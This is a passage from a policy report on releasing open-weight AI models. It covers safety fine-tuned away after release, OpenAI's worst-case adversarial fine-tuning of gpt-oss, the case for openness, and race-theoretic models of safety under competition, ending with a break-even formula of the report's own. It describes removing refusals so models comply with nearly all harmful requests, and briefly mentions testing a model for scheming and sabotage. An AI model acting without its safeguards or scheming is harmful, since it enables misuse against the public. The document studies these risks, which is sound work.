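With safeguards, the Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, so most scored below 0.05 whatever their size. But Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeepSeek built on, complied much more often. Without safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy was about 55% for the smallest Llama and 85% for the largest, which would give scores of about 0.52 and 0.81 at 95% compliance. Since guessing gets 25% on a four-choice test, the largest model's lead in real knowledge is bigger than these scores suggest.

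The gap also grew with size in the Qwen family. A tester who looked only at the released versions would therefore see similarly low risk in small and huge models. The larger models, which a rival would most want, expose the most when their refusals fail. The measure is rough because it uses harmless questions as stand-ins, and a model may answer dangerous ones less well. Dombrowski and colleagues also studied only two families.

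Once a developer has released a model's weights, it has few options. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the developer can slow the spread by no longer offering downloads, and can publish a safer replacement so that people abandon the old version sooner. Neither step removes the copies people already have. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that after OpenAI released gpt-oss, hundreds of versions appeared with the refusals removed.

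Some who can download a model lack the hardware to run it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Releasing a model this large favours states, at least until someone makes a smaller derivative or sells access cheaply. To show how cheap access can be, Commey cites estimates from the UK institute that, at advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

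### OpenAI's worst-case estimate for gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. After this training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

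In biology, it did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on every in-house test but one, where it scored one point higher. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

The training made little difference in cybersecurity. The model failed every simulated attack on a computer network unless it received hints. Wallace's team estimated that to solve three quarters of the professional-level hacking challenges, it would need 367 attempts at each.

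OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed tests of an altered version of gpt-oss-120b and found that it did not reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability of open models but would not significantly advance it.

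The open models in the comparison were DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, all of them Chinese. The study is therefore also rough evidence that gpt-oss gave China little in biology that Chinese companies hadn't already released. If anything, it overstates the gain, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the same dangerous training. But a state laboratory has more money and better data than the attacker they imagined. They also left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they judged gpt-oss far from the threshold. That ability would matter most in a race to build powerful AI.

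Judging each release against what people can already download can also hide a cumulative increase. If ten successive releases each raise the level by 5%, each looks marginal, but together they raise it by 63%. Wallace's team gives the same warning and says developers should also consider absolute risk. Özcan and colleagues call the standard a moving target and point out that no outside body oversees it. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues propose shared tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models and access to some limited to verified users.

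### The case for openness

The UK AI Security Institute calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". They let outsiders examine and test a model, and they make the market less concentrated. The institute's technical staff think the two most important precautions are curating the training data and giving auditors full access so they can test how a model behaves after someone modifies it.

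Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes safe open models as public goods, since the people who do a job know best what AI should do in it. The company accepts that release is irreversible and that refusals are not a durable safeguard. It therefore also tested versions trained to comply with harmful requests, and found that they added no material risk beyond what other open models already posed. It had Apollo Research, a safety organisation, test Inkling for scheming and sabotage, which comes closer to testing dispositions than most developers do.

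Thinking Machines wants to widen access to stronger models in stages, starting with monitored use, then allowing fine-tuning on the company's own servers, and publishing weights only when the evidence supports it. It runs a fine-tuning service of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in that stage. These stages could reduce misuse but would do little to make a rival's military AI safer, because an army is unlikely to upload its convoy orders to a foreign company's servers.

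Commey makes a different argument for openness, based on whom withholding a model actually delays. Suppose a release would give someone useful capability q, and that without it they would find a substitute at an average rate of λ per year. The expected gain that they still owe to the release after t years is

q × e^(−λt)

For a rival state that needs six months on average to get the same gain elsewhere, λ is 2, and after one year only 14% of the gain is due to the release. For someone with no other source, λ is 0 and the whole gain is still due to the release. Withholding a model therefore mainly affects people without alternatives, including petty criminals and small organisations trying to defend their networks.

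Commey argues that keeping a model private takes tools from defenders without weakening a state that already has an equivalent. In that case, the only reasons left to withhold it are misuse by others and the harm an irreversible mistake could do. In a comparison using invented values, Commey found that early access for defenders followed by public release did slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Permanent control came third, and release with minimal safeguards came last. When Commey varied the assumptions 2,048 ways, each policy came out best in some cases, and immediate release with safeguards did so most often (43.6%). Even removable safeguards helped, because they put off casual users.

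*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) also favours giving defenders a head start. In its simulations, public release gave attackers and defenders the same new ability at once, and the two sides went on racing at a higher level. Giving defenders a temporary lead improved the outcome.

Estimates of how far a rival is behind depend on the test. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models, even though it was the strongest open model yet on cyber tasks. An American company would probably add little to China's cyber abilities by releasing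 a year-old model, but releasing its newest might save Chinese laboratories months of work.

These defences of openness could justify a release even if rivals inherited none of the model's safety, but they don't establish how the release would affect a race.

### When a smaller lead is more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analyse a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins. Each team has a capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

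Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worth the risk if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e, so in this version of the race a smaller lead never makes anyone safer. With an enmity (e) of 0.8 and a lead (Δ) of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If a release then helps the second team cut the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. Halving the enmity would lower that chance to 50%.

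A release can also bring in new competitors. When nobody knows any team's capability, the equilibrium level of safety for n teams is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With µ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 67% for three. Adding teams can reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners.

More information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. For two teams with µ and e at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 67% if both know them all. A rival can learn from published weights exactly what one of the developer's models can do, but not what the developer is holding back. Economists disagree about whether such knowledge is harmful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer analysis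 by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for competitors to keep to a slower pace.

Making safety easier always helps in Armstrong and colleagues' race, if that means a team gains less by skimping on it. A larger µ represents this, because it makes differences in capability matter more than differences in safety. For two teams with no information and e = 1, raising µ from 1 to 1.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 25%, and raising µ to 2 cuts it to zero.

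The analysis includes the main drawback of a release but omits the hoped-for benefit. It assumes each team freely chooses its level of safety, so it doesn't account for a rival that keeps the released model's safety training because removing it takes effort.

### When catching up makes a rival more careful

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a race in which states can also wait. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, passing through three levels of knowledge. At any point, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. At the highest level of knowledge, the risk of disaster disappears. A state gets 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and both states get −1 if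 there is a disaster.

A laggard with little knowledge can compete only by deploying something it barely understands. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely. Whether catching up reduces the danger depends on enmity and on how good the laggard's technology is. Let p be the chance that deploying the laggard's technology ends the race, by victory or disaster, and let δ be the risk of disaster from a weaker, better-understood version. Under certain conditions on the other values, the result is:

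| Enmity × p | Which race is more dangerous? |
|---|---|
| At most 2δ | Neither, because both states wait until the technology is safe |
| Between 2δ and a higher threshold | The close race |
| Above that threshold | The race with a laggard |

With δ at 1% and p at 12%, for example, both states wait as long as enmity is below about 0.17. As enmity rises further, the laggard at first stays out of the race unless it catches up, so a gap between the states is safer. Above the higher threshold, it races even if it is still behind. These results are for the least dangerous equilibrium, so real states could do worse.

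*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some behavioural support for the theory that laggards are reckless. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to how safely their opponent had just behaved. They were playing a simplified game, so this is weak evidence about governments.

Developers often keep their best models private, so a release may close only part of the gap for a distant rival, which can be the most dangerous outcome. Stafford and colleagues find that danger is often lowest when the laggard has little chance of success, and that the laggard becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up. Between bitter enemies, closing the gap completely could be safer than closing part of it, but a developer could do that only by publishing something close to its best model for everyone to use.

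Even then, a download is a poor substitute for the catching up that makes a laggard careful. In the race that Stafford's team describes, the laggard becomes safer because it has learned more about the technology. A laboratory that downloads weights gains the ability immediately, but not the developer's experience of how the model fails. It can study the weights, as a careful laboratory would, but it can also deploy them the same day.

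Better safety can also raise the total danger. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states avoid the most powerful version available if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is below about 17%, they deploy it at every stage. Lowering the chance from 21% to 16% can make a disaster more likely overall, because the states start using a version they had avoided. Further improvements reduce the danger, since the states are already deploying that version. At higher enmity, states deploy riskier technology anyway, so a given improvement is more likely to help.

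*Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this risk compensation. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes how a breakthrough in AI safety could leave deployed systems as risky as before, even if it were cheap and shared with every company and government. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis supports a similar conclusion, since a low shared risk sustains perpetual racing and a high one rules it out.

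The same thing could happen to the convoy navy. Suppose its inherited assistant makes a serious error in one operation in 1,000, compared with two in 1,000 for the assistant it would otherwise have built. If the navy trusts the inherited assistant enough to use it in three times as many operations, it will have 50% more serious errors. Stafford's team suggests sometimes waiting to share safety research until it reduces the risk substantially, or working on the safety of a less powerful version that states might adopt instead.

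Publishing weights also gives up something a government could bargain with. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a deal in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular dangerous technology. The deal can hold without outside enforcement, but when the prize for winning is large, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. A rival that can download the same discoveries for free has no reason to promise anything in return.

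### A break-even test

None of these papers weighs inherited safety against the capability that comes with it. The following test, which is this report's own, does so in a simple way. A release lowers the overall danger if

u × k × s × B > u × A + M

Here u is the chance that the rival builds on the model, k is the chance that it then starts from the safety-trained version, and s is the share of the safety that survives. B is the risk removed if all the safety survives, A is the risk added by the rival's gain in capability, and M is the risk from all other users. B, A and M are in percentage points of disaster risk.

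With invented values of 0.5 for u and k, 4 for B, 0.6 for A and 0.3 for M, the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 × s × 4 = s and the right side is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.6. In this example, the release lowers the danger only if more than 60% of the safety survives.

Dividing both sides by u × k × B gives the break-even value directly:

s = A/(k × B) + M/(u × k × B)

The chance u that the rival uses the model appears only in the second term. If the rival is less likely to use the model, the benefit and harm from its use shrink together, but the harm from everyone else's use stays the same. The table keeps B at 4 and varies the rest.

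| Situation | u | k | A | M | Break-even s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Rival nearly always starts from the chat version | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Rival usually starts from the pretrained version | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.50 |
| Rival is far behind | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.92 |
| Rival has somewhat weaker weights of its own | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
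| Rival has equal weights and keeps them private | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.50 |
| Rival has already published equal weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A break-even value above 1 means the release adds danger even if all the safety survives. This happens if the rival usually picks the pretrained version over the safety-trained one, however good the safety training is.

As the rival's own models improve, A shrinks because the rival learns less from the release, and u shrinks because it has less reason to use foreign weights. With these numbers, the two effects cancel at first, and the break-even value stays at 0.60. When the rival reaches parity, the release no longer strengthens it, but the rival also hardly ever uses the released model. If the rival keeps its own weights private, other people still gain a new capability from the release, and the release fails the test.

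If the rival has published its weights, as Chinese developers have, other users gain little as well. The release then passes the test easily, but it lowers the danger by only 0.07 percentage points if 60% of the safety survives.

The race models affect which values of A and B are plausible. If the leader responds to a smaller lead by cutting its own safety, as in Armstrong's model, A includes the added risk. If enmity is high and the rival would become more careful at parity, A could be negative. B has to be the reduction in risk that remains after the rival has reacted to having a safer model, so B is smaller if a navy trusts its assistant too much.

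Published tests of refusals are a poor way to estimate s, because B comes mostly from dispositions. If a model kept 90% of its refusals but only 30% of its honesty, the relevant s would be much closer to 0.3, and the release in the first example would add danger. Publishing a small teacher instead would bring A and M close to zero, and then keeping even 30% could be enough to prevent the release from adding danger.
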